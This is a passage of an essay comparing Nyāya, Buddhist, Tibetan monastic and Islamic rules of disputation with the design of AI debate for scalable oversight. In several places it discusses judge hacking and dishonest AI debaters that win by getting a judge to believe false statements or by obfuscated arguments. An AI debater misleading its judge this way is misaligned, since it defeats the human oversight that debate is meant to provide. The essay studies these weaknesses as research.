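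Misleading objections rely on a superficial likeness or difference. The Nyāyasūtra lists 24, and Vātsyāyana tests them on the thesis that sound is not eternal, because effort produces it, as effort produces a pot. The thesis mattered because another school, Mīmāṃsā, rested the authority of the Vedas on the eternity of their words. One opponent replies that everything resembles a pot in that it exists, so by this reasoning everything must be non-eternal. The answer is that a likeness supports a conclusion only if the shared feature reliably goes with the property in dispute.

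Another opponent asks whether sound's non-eternity lasts forever. If it does, sound must also last forever to have it. If it doesn't, sound will at some time be eternal. Vātsyāyana answers that calling sound non-eternal only means that it comes into being and then ceases, not that sound contains a separate thing called non-eternity.

People did not always regard such replies as faults. *Futile and false rejoinders* (Prets, 2001) finds that an early Buddhist manual, the Upāyahṛdaya, treats twenty of them as valid refutations, and that the definitions in the first book of the Nyāyasūtra seem to accept them too. The distinction between a good reply and a trick therefore changed even within one tradition.

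The Nyāyasūtra also describes a debate in which nobody answers properly. The defender says that sound is non-eternal because it follows effort. The opponent objects that effort sometimes only uncovers what was already there, so the reason is inconclusive. The defender replies that the objection is inconclusive too, and the opponent says the same of that reply. Each then accuses the other of having admitted the original fault by failing to answer it. After six steps neither has established anything. The defender could have given a good answer at the third step by saying that effort uncovers a thing only when something has been hiding it, and that nothing hides a sound before someone makes it.

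### How a debater loses

The Nyāyasūtra lists 22 conditions of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*) and traces them all to misunderstanding or failure to understand. Vātsyāyana adds that a debater can meet these conditions whether the doctrine they defend is true or false. A loss therefore shows that the debater argued badly, but not that the thesis is wrong. Developers who use AI debate need a verdict to show more than this, because they treat it as evidence about whether an answer is correct.

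Several conditions deal with a debater who gives way under pressure. Suppose the defender argues that sound is non-eternal because the senses perceive it, like a pot. The opponent answers that the senses also perceive general properties, such as the cowness that all cows share, and that Nyāya holds these to be eternal. Jha translates the commentary's account of what the defender might do next:

- *Hurting the thesis.* The defender says that perhaps the pot is eternal too, and so gives up the example on which the argument depended.
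- *Shifting the thesis.* The defender points out that general properties are present everywhere, while pots and sounds are not. This is a real difference, but it amounts to a second thesis, and one thesis does not prove another.
- *Renouncing the thesis.* The defender asks, "Who says that sound is non-eternal?"

A defender who tries to save the argument by adding the difference to the reason ("because the senses perceive it and it is not present everywhere") loses under a fourth condition, *shifting the reason*. The defender has to state the reason correctly from the start. In this respect Nyāya is closer to the 2018 rules for AI debate than to OpenAI's more lenient 2019 rules.

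Other conditions concern how people speak. *Repetition* means restating the same words or idea, or spelling out what the speaker has already implied. Restatement is allowed when it serves a purpose, which is why the fifth step of an argument may repeat the first. *Irrelevance* covers cases such as a debater who sees that the reason is failing and starts explaining the grammar of the Sanskrit word for "reason". *Unintelligibility* applies when a debater has made a statement three times and neither the opponent nor the audience understands it, because the words are rare or ambiguous or the debater is speaking too fast. American policy debaters who speak very fast would risk defeat under this rule.

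*Silence* has a narrower meaning here than in competitive debating. *The Nyaya Sutras of Gotama* (Vidyabhusana, 1913) uses the word for a condition that Jha calls "non-reproduction", in which a debater fails to restate a point that the opponent has stated three times and the audience has understood. Vātsyāyana justifies this condition by arguing that nobody can refute a position without first setting it out. Having no answer is a separate condition, and so is *evasion*, in which a debater breaks off on the pretext of having work to do. Silence can end the debate under Nyāya's rules, because a single condition is enough, whereas under the tournament rule that Prasad and Nguyen borrowed, a silent debater loses only the unanswered argument.

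Two conditions of defeat make the debaters responsible for policing each other. A debater loses by overlooking an opponent's fault or by alleging a fault that isn't there.

The list mixes logic with conduct. In *Indian Logic Part 03*, Shah calls one entry, failure to reply, "hardly a logical point". That criticism is fair if the list is meant as a test of truth, but a live contest needs such rules because a debater could otherwise avoid losing by stalling.

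### Opponents, assemblies and judges

The Nyāya rules assume an audience, whose understanding decides who is at fault when communication breaks down. The opponent loses after failing to understand a statement that the audience understood, and the speaker loses if nobody understood it. The audience also has to act when a debater overlooks a fault. Since the person who committed the fault can hardly point it out, Vātsyāyana leaves the matter to the audience, once someone asks it, "Who is defeated?" Later writers said a formal contest had four parts: the two debaters, the assessors and a president. A joint inquiry between a teacher and a pupil needs no judge.

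The Caraka-saṃhitā gives much franker advice about audiences. It recommends that physicians discuss their science with each other because discussion increases their knowledge, trains them to speak and spreads their fame. It adds that teachers normally reveal their secrets to pupils slowly, but may blurt them out in the excitement of trying to win.

These discussions can be friendly or hostile. In a friendly one, learned colleagues question each other without fear of losing. Unlike Nyāya, the compendium uses *vāda* for hostile debate and divides it into jalpa and vitaṇḍā. In its example of jalpa, one person holds that rebirth exists and the other that it doesn't, and each defends their own view and attacks the other's. In vitaṇḍā, a speaker only finds faults in the other's view.

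The *Charak Samhita* advises physicians to compare their own strengths and weaknesses with an opponent's before entering a hostile discussion. The siva.sh translation lists learning, memory, quick thinking and eloquence as strengths, and a bad temper, timidity and inattention as weaknesses. The physician should judge whether the opponent is superior, equal or inferior, and then whether the assembly is learned or ignorant, and friendly, neutral or hostile. Prets summarises the advice as debating only an equal or inferior opponent, and never in front of a hostile assembly.

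A debater should match tactics to the opponent's weakness, overwhelming an unlearned opponent with long quotations, wearing out an irritable one and frightening a timid one. Before an ignorant but friendly or neutral assembly, the debater should use long, tangled sentences, mock the opponent and leave no opening for a reply. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic* (2020), translates some suggested lines, among them "You should learn for another year." The debater should also win the assembly's confidence beforehand, get it to choose a favourable subject, and then pretend that the assembly will set the subject and rules independently.

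Researchers on AI debate would call much of this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's errors or biases instead of by being right. The compendium teaches debaters to take advantage of the fact that the same argument can succeed before one audience and fail before another. It also sets some limits. Some authorities would have used these methods even against a superior opponent, but the compendium reports that the wise do not recommend quarrelling with one. Its list of ways to lose includes failing to understand a statement made three times before a learned assembly, so the standard in that case is what knowledgeable listeners can follow.

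### The hedge of thorns

Nyāya presented its rules as a path to truth, so it needed a reason to allow debate that aims only at victory. The Nyāyasūtra says that people use jalpa and vitaṇḍā to protect their grasp of the truth, as they use thorny branches to protect seedlings. Preisendanz argues that this passage came from another debate text, since it uses a different word for friendly debate. The Upāyahṛdaya has a similar image, of thorns planted around mango trees, but uses it to justify writing a treatise on debate and says the aim isn't victory.

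Vātsyāyana says the hedge protects people who are working towards knowledge but don't yet have it, and who still have their faults. Such a person may hold a true belief for reasons they can't yet defend, and give it up to the first clever opponent. He accepts the desire to win as a motive in these contests, but not the desire for profit, honour or fame. Bhāsarvajña, a later Nyāya philosopher, identifies the Buddhists as the animals that would eat the young shoots without the hedge.

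How far this licenses cheating is less clear. Prets (2003), in *Parley reason and rejoinder*, takes the aim of these contests to be victory, even by tricky means. Yet the Nyāyasūtra also explains why every trick is faulty and how to answer it. One way to reconcile the two is that debaters may try tricks, but their opponents have to catch them. One commentator counts every misleading objection as alleging a fault that isn't there, so a debater who tries one loses if caught. An opponent who misses it loses instead. Both sides therefore have a reason to learn the tricks. As in AI debate, exposing a bad argument is left to the opponent, so a poor defender can lose a good case.

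The defence is also weak because everyone thinks their own doctrine is the seedling. A Buddhist could use the same comparison to defend the opposite belief, and an onlooker couldn't tell from it which belief deserves protection.

### Dharmakīrti's two conditions

The most important reply came from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher whose works later shaped Tibetan monastic debate. He wrote a book on victory and defeat, the Vādanyāya. In *Vadanyaya of Dharmakirti* (1993), Gokhale explains the Vādanyāya's title as "the logic of debate" in a broad sense.

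Dharmakīrti rejects debate among people who want to win. He argues that if protecting the truth justified trickery, it would also justify scratching the opponent, slapping them, attacking them with weapons or setting them on fire, none of which establishes anything. Only stating a sound proof and exposing an unsound one can protect the truth, so a sound argument needs no tricks. His alternative is what he calls the debate of well-educated people, whose purpose is to help others.

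He then replaces the 22 conditions of defeat with two, one for each role. The proponent loses by stating something that isn't part of a proof, or by leaving out something that is. The opponent loses by missing a real flaw or alleging a false one. He reads the first condition in five ways and the second in two, so the reduction is less drastic than it looks. But a debater can no longer lose for a lapse that doesn't affect the proof or its refutation.

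One of Dharmakīrti's objections concerns the defender who asks, "Who says that sound is non-eternal?" He sees no need for a separate condition of defeat here, because the opponent has already shown that the defender's reason is inconclusive. A Nyāya commentator answers that the defender retracts the thesis before the opponent has finished showing this, and so loses by retracting. Both agree that the defender has lost, but they differ on whether the judge should look at the quality of the proof or the order of events.

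Dharmakīrti also changes what counts as winning. A proponent wins by explaining the truth to others, and an opponent wins by pointing out a real flaw and so removing a misunderstanding. Sasaki works through a case in which the proponent gives a correct proof, the opponent alleges a flaw that doesn't exist, and the proponent fails to correct the mistake. Neither wins, because the listeners are left with a false objection to the proof. Under the older rules, the opponent would have met a condition of defeat by making a false charge, and the proponent might have met one too by letting it pass.

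Dharmakīrti wants the discussion to happen before witnesses, and he considers it a success if bystanders are not misled, even when an opponent attached to the other side refuses to understand. He includes the audience among the people a debate should help, whereas the debater in the Caraka-saṃhitā treats the assembly as something to manage.

Nyāya philosophers defended their list of 22 conditions. Jayanta replied that these were only illustrations, and that Dharmakīrti's two conditions restated Nyāya's own definition of defeat as misunderstanding or failure to understand. Shah thinks this misses Dharmakīrti's point that anyone with a theory of false reasons doesn't need a separate theory of defeat. Others made concessions. Bhāsarvajña says that a person free from passion should enter a combative debate only when someone provokes it and it can't be avoided, and then to benefit others as well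 as to protect the truth. Sasaki sees Dharmakīrti's influence in this.

Each side had a plausible account of how its rules served truth. Nyāya thinkers worried that a true doctrine could disappear if its defenders argued fairly against hostile and skilful opponents. Dharmakīrti was concerned with what listeners took away from a debate, and he thought a victory by trickery gave them nothing worth having. His rules also demand more of a judge, who has to recognise a sound proof and a real flaw, while a Nyāya judge can sometimes decide by counting how many times a statement has been repeated.

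### What wins, which moves count and what is worth debating

Classical Indian writers on debate gave different accounts of what it takes to win. Joint inquiry has no winner, and the participants stop when they have weighed both sides and reached a settled view. In a Nyāya contest, the opponent's failure is enough for a win, even if it is a failure of memory or nerve. Dharmakīrti requires a positive achievement from the winner, so he has to accept that some debates have no winner. That would be awkward for AI developers who need a training signal from every debate, though they could record such a case as a draw.

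Whether a move is admissible depends partly on the kind of debate. In vitaṇḍā, a debater may attack a thesis without offering another, but Dharmakīrti rejects this form because a dispute needs two positions. The Nyāyasūtra allows quibbles only in contests, not in joint inquiry. In all of these, the speaker is expected to give a reason, and Nyāya's five-part form also ties the reason to a case that the other side already accepts, which places the burden of proof on whoever puts forward a thesis.

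In Nyāya, a question merits debate only if it is in doubt and there is some purpose in settling it. Vātsyāyana says that reasoning applies where there is doubt, for instance because two respectable opinions conflict, and not to what is wholly unknown or already settled. These conditions still allow debate about the self, rebirth and the authority of scripture, none of which a judge could look up. The debaters must also agree on an example, which rules out questions for which they share no relevant case. The Caraka-saṃhitā adds that a physician should not debate before a hostile assembly, whatever the question.

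## Buddhist question types and Tibetan monastic debate

Nyāya writers asked whether a question was in doubt and worth settling. Early Buddhists also asked what sort of answer it deserved. In a short discourse translated as *Questions*, from the Pali canon, the oldest complete collection of Buddhist scriptures, the Buddha divides questions into four kinds. Some call for a categorical answer, such as a plain yes or no, some for an analytical answer that defines or redefines the terms, and some for a counter-question. A monk should put the fourth kind aside. The Buddha calls a monk who can tell the four kinds apart "hard to defeat", so the skill was useful in argument as well as in teaching.

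Tan's *Kathavatthu Sutta* gives an example of the first kind. King Ajātasattu asks the Buddha whether he can point to a benefit of the religious life that is visible here and now, and the Buddha answers that he can.

The discourse to Prince Abhaya illustrates the second and third kinds in one conversation. The leader of the Jains, a rival movement, sends the prince to ask whether the Buddha would ever say something that others find disagreeable. If the Buddha says yes, the prince is to ask how he differs from ordinary people. If he says no, the prince is to remind him of his harsh words about a monk named Devadatta. The Buddha replies that the question has no categorical answer and asks what the prince would do if the baby on his lap put a stick or pebble in its mouth. The prince says he would take it out, even if that drew blood, because he cares about the child. The Buddha then makes his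 distinction, explaining that he says disagreeable things when they are true and beneficial and the time is right.

The fourth kind of question appears in the discourse to Māluṅkyāputta, a monk who threatens to leave the order unless the Buddha tells him whether the world is eternal and whether an enlightened person exists after death. The Buddha declines to answer and compares him to a man shot with a poisoned arrow who won't let the surgeon remove it until he knows the archer's name and clan.

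Experimenters who assign two opposing answers to AI debaters treat every question as one of the first kind. This arrangement would handle Abhaya's question badly, because both "yes" and "no" mislead unless someone adds the distinction, and a debater who must defend one of them has little reason to add it.

### The challenger and the defender

Tibetan monks later developed a form of debate in which nearly every question gets one of three fixed answers. They took much of their theory from Dharmakīrti but changed the practice. Debate matters most in the Geluk school, whose great monasteries include Sera. Sera was founded near Lhasa in 1419 and re-established by exiles in southern India in the early 1970s. Dreyfus, a former monk and the first Westerner to earn the school's highest degree, describes Tibetan debate in *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping* (2003). Lempert, an anthropologist who did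 fieldwork at Sera, describes it in *Interaction Rescaled* (2012).

The defender sits, puts forward a thesis and is responsible for its truth. The challenger stands and asks questions without holding a thesis. His questions must be clear, follow from what the two have already said, and help to defeat the defender, but according to Dreyfus they needn't be true. The challenger's role is close to vitaṇḍā, the purely critical debate that Dharmakīrti rejected, except that monks take turns at both roles.

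Most of the challenger's questions are "consequences", which have the form "It follows that A is B because it is C." The defender has three replies, which Dreyfus illustrates with dogs:

- *I accept.* The defender agrees that A is B.
- *The reason is not established.* The defender denies that A is C. This is the right reply to "It follows that all dogs are intelligent because they are primates."
- *There is no pervasion.* The defender denies that everything that is C is also B. This is the right reply to "It follows that all dogs are primates because they are mammals."

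The three replies cover every case, because anyone who grants that A is C, and that every C is B, must also grant that A is B. The challenger therefore always learns which part of the argument the defender rejects. A defender who starts explaining "What I really mean is…" makes a bad impression, and the challenger may tell him to give one of the three answers.

Badly formed questions are an exception. If a question is ambiguous or a trap like "Did you bring back the computer you stole?", the defender may say that the subject is faulty. Otherwise he has to draw distinctions one step at a time, by denying a reason or a pervasion. Abhaya's question would be hard to handle this way, because the Buddha's answer depended on an explanation.

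Some Tibetans thought three answers were too few. *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate* (Jamtsho, 2026) explains that the thirteenth-century scholar Sakya Paṇḍita followed Indian practice and allowed four. He split "no pervasion" according to whether the reason merely fails to prove the conclusion or rules it out. For example, being a mammal doesn't prove that a dog is a primate, but it rules out that a dog is a bird. Dreyfus reports that even monasteries outside the Geluk school kept the three answers.

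### Whether all colours are red

Beginners learn the procedure from manuals called the *Collected Topics*. UMA Tibet's *How to Fling a Consequence* explains the first debate, in which the defender has to hold that whatever is a colour is necessarily red. The position is deliberately absurd so that students can concentrate on the moves.

The challenger needs a colour that isn't red, and he chooses the colour of a white religious shell. His first consequence is that the shell's colour must be red, because it is a colour.

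If the defender replies that there is no pervasion, he denies his own thesis, that whatever is a colour is red, and loses at once. If he replies that the reason is not established, he denies that the shell's colour is a colour. The challenger can answer that it must be a colour because it is white, and the defender then has to deny either that the colour of a white shell is white or that white is a colour.

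If the defender accepts instead, he is committed to saying that the colour of a white shell is red. The challenger then says it follows that this colour is not red, because it is white. The defender can hardly deny the reason. If he denies the pervasion, he must hold that something can be both white and red, and the challenger will press him for an example. If he accepts the conclusion, he has said both that the colour is red and that it isn't. According to Perdue's *Tibetan Buddhist Debate*, the challenger marks such a contradiction by shouting "Tsa!", meaning that the earlier claim is finished.

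The defender hasn't yet given up the thesis itself, so the challenger repeats his first consequence. The defender can no longer accept it, because he has just agreed that the shell's colour isn't red, and he can't deny that it is a colour. He can only answer that there is no pervasion. That answer gives up his original thesis that every colour is red, so the challenger shouts "Tsa!" three times. He also slaps the back of his right hand against his left palm, instead of clapping his palms together as he would for an ordinary question.

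The challenger wins with the defender's own answers and never has to prove anything about colours, much as Bob wins the prime-counting game by choosing which of Alice's claims she must break down next. That game ends in a division the judge can do, whereas this debate ends in two statements by the defender that cannot both be true. The challenger also needs the defender to agree that nothing is both white and red. If the defender refuses, they have to argue about that first.

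### What the format tests

Most theses are harder to refute than the one about red. Dreyfus describes a debate about the Buddhist doctrine that things are impermanent because they are momentary. The defender says that "momentary" means lasting only a brief moment. When the challenger points to a mountain, the defender agrees that it too lasts only a moment. The challenger then asks whether the defender has never seen a person older than a moment.

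The challenger could stop there and laugh at the defender. Dreyfus says that debaters prefer not to win this way, because a ridiculous claim is hard to tell apart from one that is surprising but correct. Instead, the challenger tries to make the defender grant that the mountain is older than a moment, then that it lasts for more than a moment, and finally that his own explanation of "momentary" was wrong. The defender may resist by distinguishing "being older than" from "lasting for more than". If the distinction holds, both have learned something about the doctrine.

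The format therefore tests whether the defender's claims are consistent and whether he can keep them consistent under pressure. A defender can survive a weak challenger with a view that is false but consistent, and he can lose with a true thesis because he forgot what he said earlier. He also has to answer quickly. If he hesitates, the challenger claps and calls "chir, chir, chir" ("why?"), and in a formal debate the audience joins in. The final debate before a monk's own monastery lasts up to ten hours, with hundreds or thousands of monks helping the questioner.

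Formal debates test memory too. Lempert transcribes one that opens with three syllables from a textbook. The defendant must identify the sentence they come from, recite it, name the section that contains it, and then work up through the book's outline. This defendant couldn't place the syllables until the challenger had given him several hints and the other monks had chanted taunts at him.

Another of Lempert's transcripts shows how little the challenger's own beliefs matter. The defender is about ten and the challenger about two years older. The challenger asks how many kinds of colour there are, and the defender says two. The challenger replies, "it follows that there are not two", though both should know the passage by heart. The defender tells him that he has left out the reason and supplies the missing words. The challenger repeats them, the defender denies the reason, and the challenger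 switches to the opposite claim. The defender accepts it and names the two kinds, primary and secondary.

In AI debate, a dishonest debater gains when the judge believes a false statement. A Tibetan challenger gains from a false statement only if the defender accepts it or rejects it in a way that conflicts with his other answers. It is therefore fairly safe to let challengers say things they don't believe if the defender is competent. A weak defender has less protection, because there is no neutral judge to notice when he accepts something false.

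### Inquiry or training in doctrine

Scholars disagree about whether Tibetan monastic debate is open inquiry or a way of teaching monks to defend what they already accept. Lempert argues for the second view. Sera has two colleges, Jey and Mey, which use different textbooks, and the well-socialised monks he asked attributed the division to differences in doctrine. The challenger attacks the doctrine, and the defendant has to show it is consistent. One of the harshest taunts accuses the defendant of contradicting the text. Lempert reports that defendants don't openly contradict their college's textbooks in public, especially in formal debates. He interprets the defendant's calm under attack as a display of the doctrine's stability, and says a poor performance may unsettle the whole college.

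Other writers emphasise inquiry. Perdue says that debaters are trying to understand the nature of reality, and that their tools apply to any subject. Samdhong Rinpoche points out in *Tibetan Debate, a Dialectic Process of Disputation* (2014) that the Buddha did not accept scripture as proof and encouraged people to find the truth by reasoning and debate. Nemoto describes the "proper opponent" of Tibetan theory in *Who is a Proper Opponent?* (2013) as someone who seeks the truth and does not set out to refute the other side. These accounts mainly describe the purpose of debate, so they could all be correct even if Lempert is right about what happens at Sera.

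According to Dreyfus, Tibetan scholars disagree about the purpose of debate, and this affects how they treat quotations. A debater may support a claim by quoting an authoritative author, although Buddhist logic forbids citing a text for something that one can establish in another way. Scholars who see debate mostly as a way to absorb the great texts approve of quoting because it helps students remember them. Those who see debate as inquiry take a quotation as a sign that the debater has run out of arguments. In the AI experiments on stories, by contrast, quotations are evidence only of what the story says.

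Dreyfus's evidence suggests that a debate is much more likely to change how a monk understands a doctrine than whether he holds it. Monks often question particular interpretations in their manuals, and different teachers hold conflicting views. A defender may even deny, for the sake of argument, that all things are momentary, and taunt the challenger to prove this basic Buddhist tenet. But few scholars are willing to give up the hierarchy of commentaries through which they read the old texts, and scholars tend to return to its interpretations despite their doubts.

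The two aims can also be hard to separate. The Dalai Lama has urged Tibetans in exile to study reasoning, partly because those who can't give reasons for their religion may be unable to answer people who challenge it. A former abbot of Mey told Lempert that debate makes a monk's knowledge of Buddhism "firm". In *Review of 'Discipline and Debate'*, Sullivan (2014) doubts that such speeches, or Western onlookers' expectations, explain much about monastic life. He suggests that the monks may simply be doing what they have always done.

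### Winning without a judge

A defender formally loses only if he directly contradicts himself. Dreyfus thinks this may explain why Tibetan debates have no official witness, since noticing a contradiction takes no special skill. Other endings are less clear. The challenger may run out of questions, the defender may give an answer that shows his view is well founded, or the two may reach a stalemate. Participants and listeners then form their own opinions, which often conflict.

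Earlier Tibetan theorists did include an arbiter. Jamtsho compares Sakya Paṇḍita with his teacher, mTshur ston, who listed sixteen ways to be defeated. Six apply to the defendant, six to the opponent and three to the arbiter, who can lose by failing to judge a disagreement, judging it wrongly or giving a judgement that doesn't fit the context. The last, not paying attention, applies to all three participants. Sakya Paṇḍita objected that an arbiter can neither win nor lose, and returned to Dharmakīrti's rules. Under mTshur ston's list, a judge who made the errors that worry AI debate researchers would have been defeated.

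The defender has few moves, but the challenger may hide the conclusion he is working toward, mock the defender, and argue from premises he himself thinks are false. Neither may appeal to a teacher, because saying "my teacher said so" amounts to admitting that one can't think for oneself. Sakya Paṇḍita, following Dharmakīrti, adds that overcoming someone by lies and trickery is not a victory.

Monks debate philosophy most intensely, including logic, the nature of knowledge and the doctrine of emptiness. They treat moral rules differently. Their theory of knowledge holds that neither experience nor reasoning can show which actions will lead to a bad rebirth, so people must rely on the Buddha's word. Monks debate the texts on monastic discipline to learn what they contain, and often hold a less formal conversation instead.

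## Islamic disputation and the order of objections

Muslim jurists, like Tibetan monks, took their moral rules from revelation. But the Qur'an and the reports of the Prophet's words and deeds don't cover every case, and the jurists argued about the rest. Over some six centuries, they and the theologians worked out methods for such arguments. Around 1300, the logician and jurist Shams al-Dīn al-Samarqandī turned these methods into a general discipline, *ādāb al-baḥth wa-l-munāẓara*, roughly "the proper conduct of inquiry and disputation". Its rules mostly concern who may object to what, and who must then prove something.

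### From legal disputes to a general method

Scholars called the older art *jadal*, or dialectic. *What Do We Do with Arguments?* (Oruç 2022) describes four questions that a theologian would ask an opponent. What is your position? What is your evidence? How does the evidence support the position? Does the same cause give an acceptable result in a similar case? The first two only gather information, and criticism begins with the third.

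Jurists followed a similar sequence. The Qur'an forbids wine, for example, but people could dispute whether date brandy is unlawful too. A jurist who thinks so might argue that wine is unlawful because it intoxicates, and that date brandy also intoxicates. The questioner then looks for an intoxicant that the sources allow. If one exists, intoxication can't be the cause of the ruling, and the argument fails.

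Al-Shīrāzī, an eleventh-century jurist, tested a proposed cause by checking that the ruling was present wherever the cause was present and absent wherever it was absent. According to Rahman and Young (2022), in *Argumentation and Arabic Philosophy of Language*, he allowed weaker arguments when nobody could identify the cause. A jurist could then argue from parallels between rulings or, as a controversial last resort, from mere resemblance. Some manuals of the period contain more than three hundred patterns of argument, including cooperative moves as well as hostile ones, and a challenger may prompt the other side to repair its case. These jurists combined joint inquiry and arguing to win in a single debate, whereas Nyāya writers had classified them separately.

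Historians disagree about who developed the method first. Miller, in *Islamic Disputation Theory*, argues that jurists adopted it from theologians. Young finds the same patterns in eighth-century legal disputes, which predate the first theological manuals. Oruç thinks the question needs more research. Karabela's dissertation, *The development of dialectic and argumentation theory in post-classical Islamic intellectual history* (2011), also traces dialectic among poets, grammarians and philosophers.

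Al-Samarqandī started from a manual of legal dispute by his teacher, al-Nasafī, according to *The Last Evolution Towards the Ādāb al-Baḥth Revolution*. He generalized its methods and illustrated them with one problem each from theology, philosophy and law. The legal problem is whether a father may compel an adult virgin daughter to marry. *Al-Samarqandī's Third Masʾala* (2018) shows that he defended the Shāfiʿī school's view that the father may, although he belonged to the rival Ḥanafī school.

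Belhaj (2016), in *Ādāb al-Baḥth wa-al-Munāẓara*, traces the discipline's logical and ethical principles to Aristotelian logic and Islamic law. Karabela (2013), in *Cedel ile Burhān Arasında*, places it in a longer contest between dialectic, which starts from accepted opinions, and demonstration, which starts from premises that are certain. In his view, demonstration won. Al-Samarqandī's treatise attracted about fifty commentaries, and students learned the subject after Arabic and logic. Saçaklızade, an eighteenth-century Ottoman scholar, said that a student who hadn't mastered it couldn't understand law or theology.

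### The three objections

Taşköprüzade, an Ottoman judge and scholar who died in 1561, wrote one of the clearest short accounts, which Arif (2020) translates in *The Art of Debate in Islam*. The claimant puts forward a thesis and has to prove it. The questioner needs no thesis of their own, like the challenger in Tibet, and can object in three ways.

| Objection | What the questioner must supply | How the claimant may reply |
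|---|---|---|
| To a premise (*munāqaḍa*) | Nothing, though a reason for doubt may help | Prove the premise, point out that it is evident or already conceded, or prove the thesis another way |
| To the proof as a whole (*naqḍ*) | A reason why it fails | Answer that reason, or prove the thesis another way |
| By counter-proof (*muʿāraḍa*) | A proof of a conclusion that contradicts the thesis | Attack the counter-proof, now in the role of questioner |

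The first objection requires the least from the questioner, because the claimant must prove any premise that is neither evident nor conceded. If the questioner adds a reason for doubt, the claimant usually gains nothing by refuting it. Suppose that in the vacation debate Bob doubts Alice's claim that the passport will arrive late, and mentions a cousin who got one in a week. Alice might show that the cousin applied in another country, but she would still have to prove that this passport will be late. Refuting the reason is enough only if there is no other possible ground for doubting the premise.

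The second objection moves part of the burden to the questioner, who must say why the proof fails. It may be circular, lead to an infinite regress, or prove too much. Saçaklızade's example of the last is a philosopher who argues that the world is eternal. Every effect of an eternal being is eternal, the philosopher says, and the world is an effect of an eternal being. The questioner replies that today's events are also effects of an eternal being, so by the same reasoning they are eternal too, which is plainly false. (Arif gives this example in a note on the first objection, and it does single out a false premise, but the method is the one he describes under the second.)

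The philosopher could accept the consequence, but that would be hard to do in this case. A better reply would be that the two cases differ because today's events come from the eternal being only through a chain of other causes. If that reply works, the questioner has to find another reason, and if it fails, the philosopher needs a new proof. Either way, the questioner has not shown that the world had a beginning.

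With the third objection, the questioner takes on the whole burden of proof. They grant that the claimant has an argument but offer another for the opposite conclusion. The roles then reverse, and the original claimant may use any of the three objections against the new argument.

### A debate about jewellery

Al-Kīlānī, a fifteenth-century commentator on al-Samarqandī, illustrates the counter-proof with a dispute about *zakāt*, the Islamic alms tax. The claimant holds that women owe no tax on their jewellery.

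1. The claimant argues that if the tax fell on women's jewellery, it would also fall on girls' jewellery. Everyone agrees that it doesn't fall on girls' jewellery, so it doesn't fall on women's either.
2. The questioner objects to the first premise, that a tax on one would mean a tax on the other.
3. The claimant offers a proof of it. Suppose the tax falls on women's jewellery. Then it is false that the tax falls on neither kind. In that case it falls on both, and therefore on girls' jewellery.
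4. The questioner objects to each part of this proof in turn. The claimant replies that some parts are obvious and gives further proofs of the others.
5. The questioner then changes tactics and offers a counter-proof. If the tax didn't fall on women's jewellery, it wouldn't fall on something else that everyone agrees is taxable. Therefore it does fall on women's jewellery.

The questioner supports the counter-proof by copying the claimant's reasoning. If the tax doesn't fall on women's jewellery, the questioner argues, then it is false that it falls on both the jewellery and the other thing. In that case it falls on neither, which contradicts what everyone accepts.

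Both arguments contain the same mistake. If it is false that the tax falls on neither of two things, it may still fall on only one of them. The questioner, for example, holds that women's jewellery is taxable and girls' jewellery isn't. The claimant, who is now the questioner, could expose the mistake in the counter-proof, but that would also expose it in the original proof. Either way the claimant's argument fails, and without a different one, the claimant has lost.

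The questioner never had to say where the mistake was. The 2018 rules for AI debate require a critic of a very long proof to name its first error, which is hard against an obfuscated argument. An honest debater could instead show that the argument is flawed by using the same reasoning to reach an absurd or opposite conclusion, without finding the faulty step. But such a parallel isn't always available, and a dishonest debater could offer one that only looks similar. The judge would then have to decide whether the two arguments really share a pattern.

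### Obstinacy and usurpation

Taşköprüzade bars the questioner from rejecting a whole proof without giving a reason, or opposing the thesis without an argument. He calls both *mukābara*, which Arif translates as "arrogance" or "obstinacy". Without this rule, a questioner could answer every proof with "I don't accept it" and never lose. The questioner may still reject a premise without giving a reason, because the claimant then knows exactly what to prove next.

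The rule is easy to apply when it concerns only what a debater has said. But al-Jurjānī's *Book of Definitions* also uses the word for debating to silence an opponent instead of to show the truth, and for rejecting something one knows to be true. A judge can check a transcript for missing reasons, but can't easily tell from it what the debater knew or wanted.

*Ghaṣb*, or usurpation, means taking over the other side's role. A questioner who doubts a premise may ask for proof and give a reason for the doubt, but may not try to prove the premise false. That would make the questioner a claimant while the first claimant still has to prove the premise, which Taşköprüzade warns would lead to an unruly clash. Once the claimant has argued for the premise, the questioner may sometimes argue against it, so an argument that is barred early in the debate can be allowed later.

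Most AI debates would break this rule from the start. When two debaters give simultaneous opening speeches for opposing answers, both are claimants, so neither can win just by asking for proof. The proposer and critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are closer to the Ottoman roles, since only the proposer has to offer a solution. But the critic still takes a position on whether the solution is right, which a questioner doesn't have to do.

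Another rule covers debaters who only report someone else's thesis. The questioner can't ask them to defend it, but can ask them to show that the report is accurate. Similarly, in AI debates about stories, software checks that quotations are accurate. The Ottoman rule would let an AI system present a published finding without defending it, which may be too lenient when the dispute is about whether the finding is sound.

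Oruç notes that the writers named several of these offences after faults of character, such as arrogance and haste. He also distinguishes relevance from admissibility. A move's relevance depends on the argument, but its admissibility also depends on how the debater behaves, so a relevant point can be inadmissible.

### Two ways for a debate to end

According to Taşköprüzade, a debate can end in two ways. In *ifḥām*, or silencing, the claimant can offer no further proof. In *ilzām*, or compulsion, the claimant's argument reaches a premise that the questioner has to concede, and the questioner has no objection left. Taşköprüzade reasons that one of these must happen because nobody can keep proving or objecting forever.

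A disputation can't end in a draw, because a claimant who fails to prove the thesis loses. Compulsion gives the questioner a reason to accept the thesis, whereas silencing shows only that this claimant couldn't prove it. If one AI debater argued that the world is eternal and the other that it had a beginning, the judge might declare the second the winner after the exchange about today's events, even though neither had offered evidence of a beginning.

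*Ilzām* also depends on what people have to concede. Arif's translation mentions propositions that are necessarily true or widely accepted. Oruç lists six kinds of premise that logicians regarded as beyond dispute:

- axioms, such as that a whole is greater than its part;
- things people observe, such as the sunrise;
- things repeated trials have established, such as that a medicine cures an illness;
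- things people know by intuition;
- reports from so many people that they can't all be lying, such as that a distant city exists;
- statements whose proof comes to mind with them, such as that four is even.

Most people anywhere would accept these examples. In the jewellery debate, however, the decisive premises rest on agreement among Muslim jurists. Someone who didn't recognise that agreement as a source of law could keep objecting without either side breaking a rule. Taşköprüzade's treatise gives no task to a judge, so the debaters have to recognise when a premise is beyond dispute. In AI debate, the judge would have to decide this.

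### One correct answer or several

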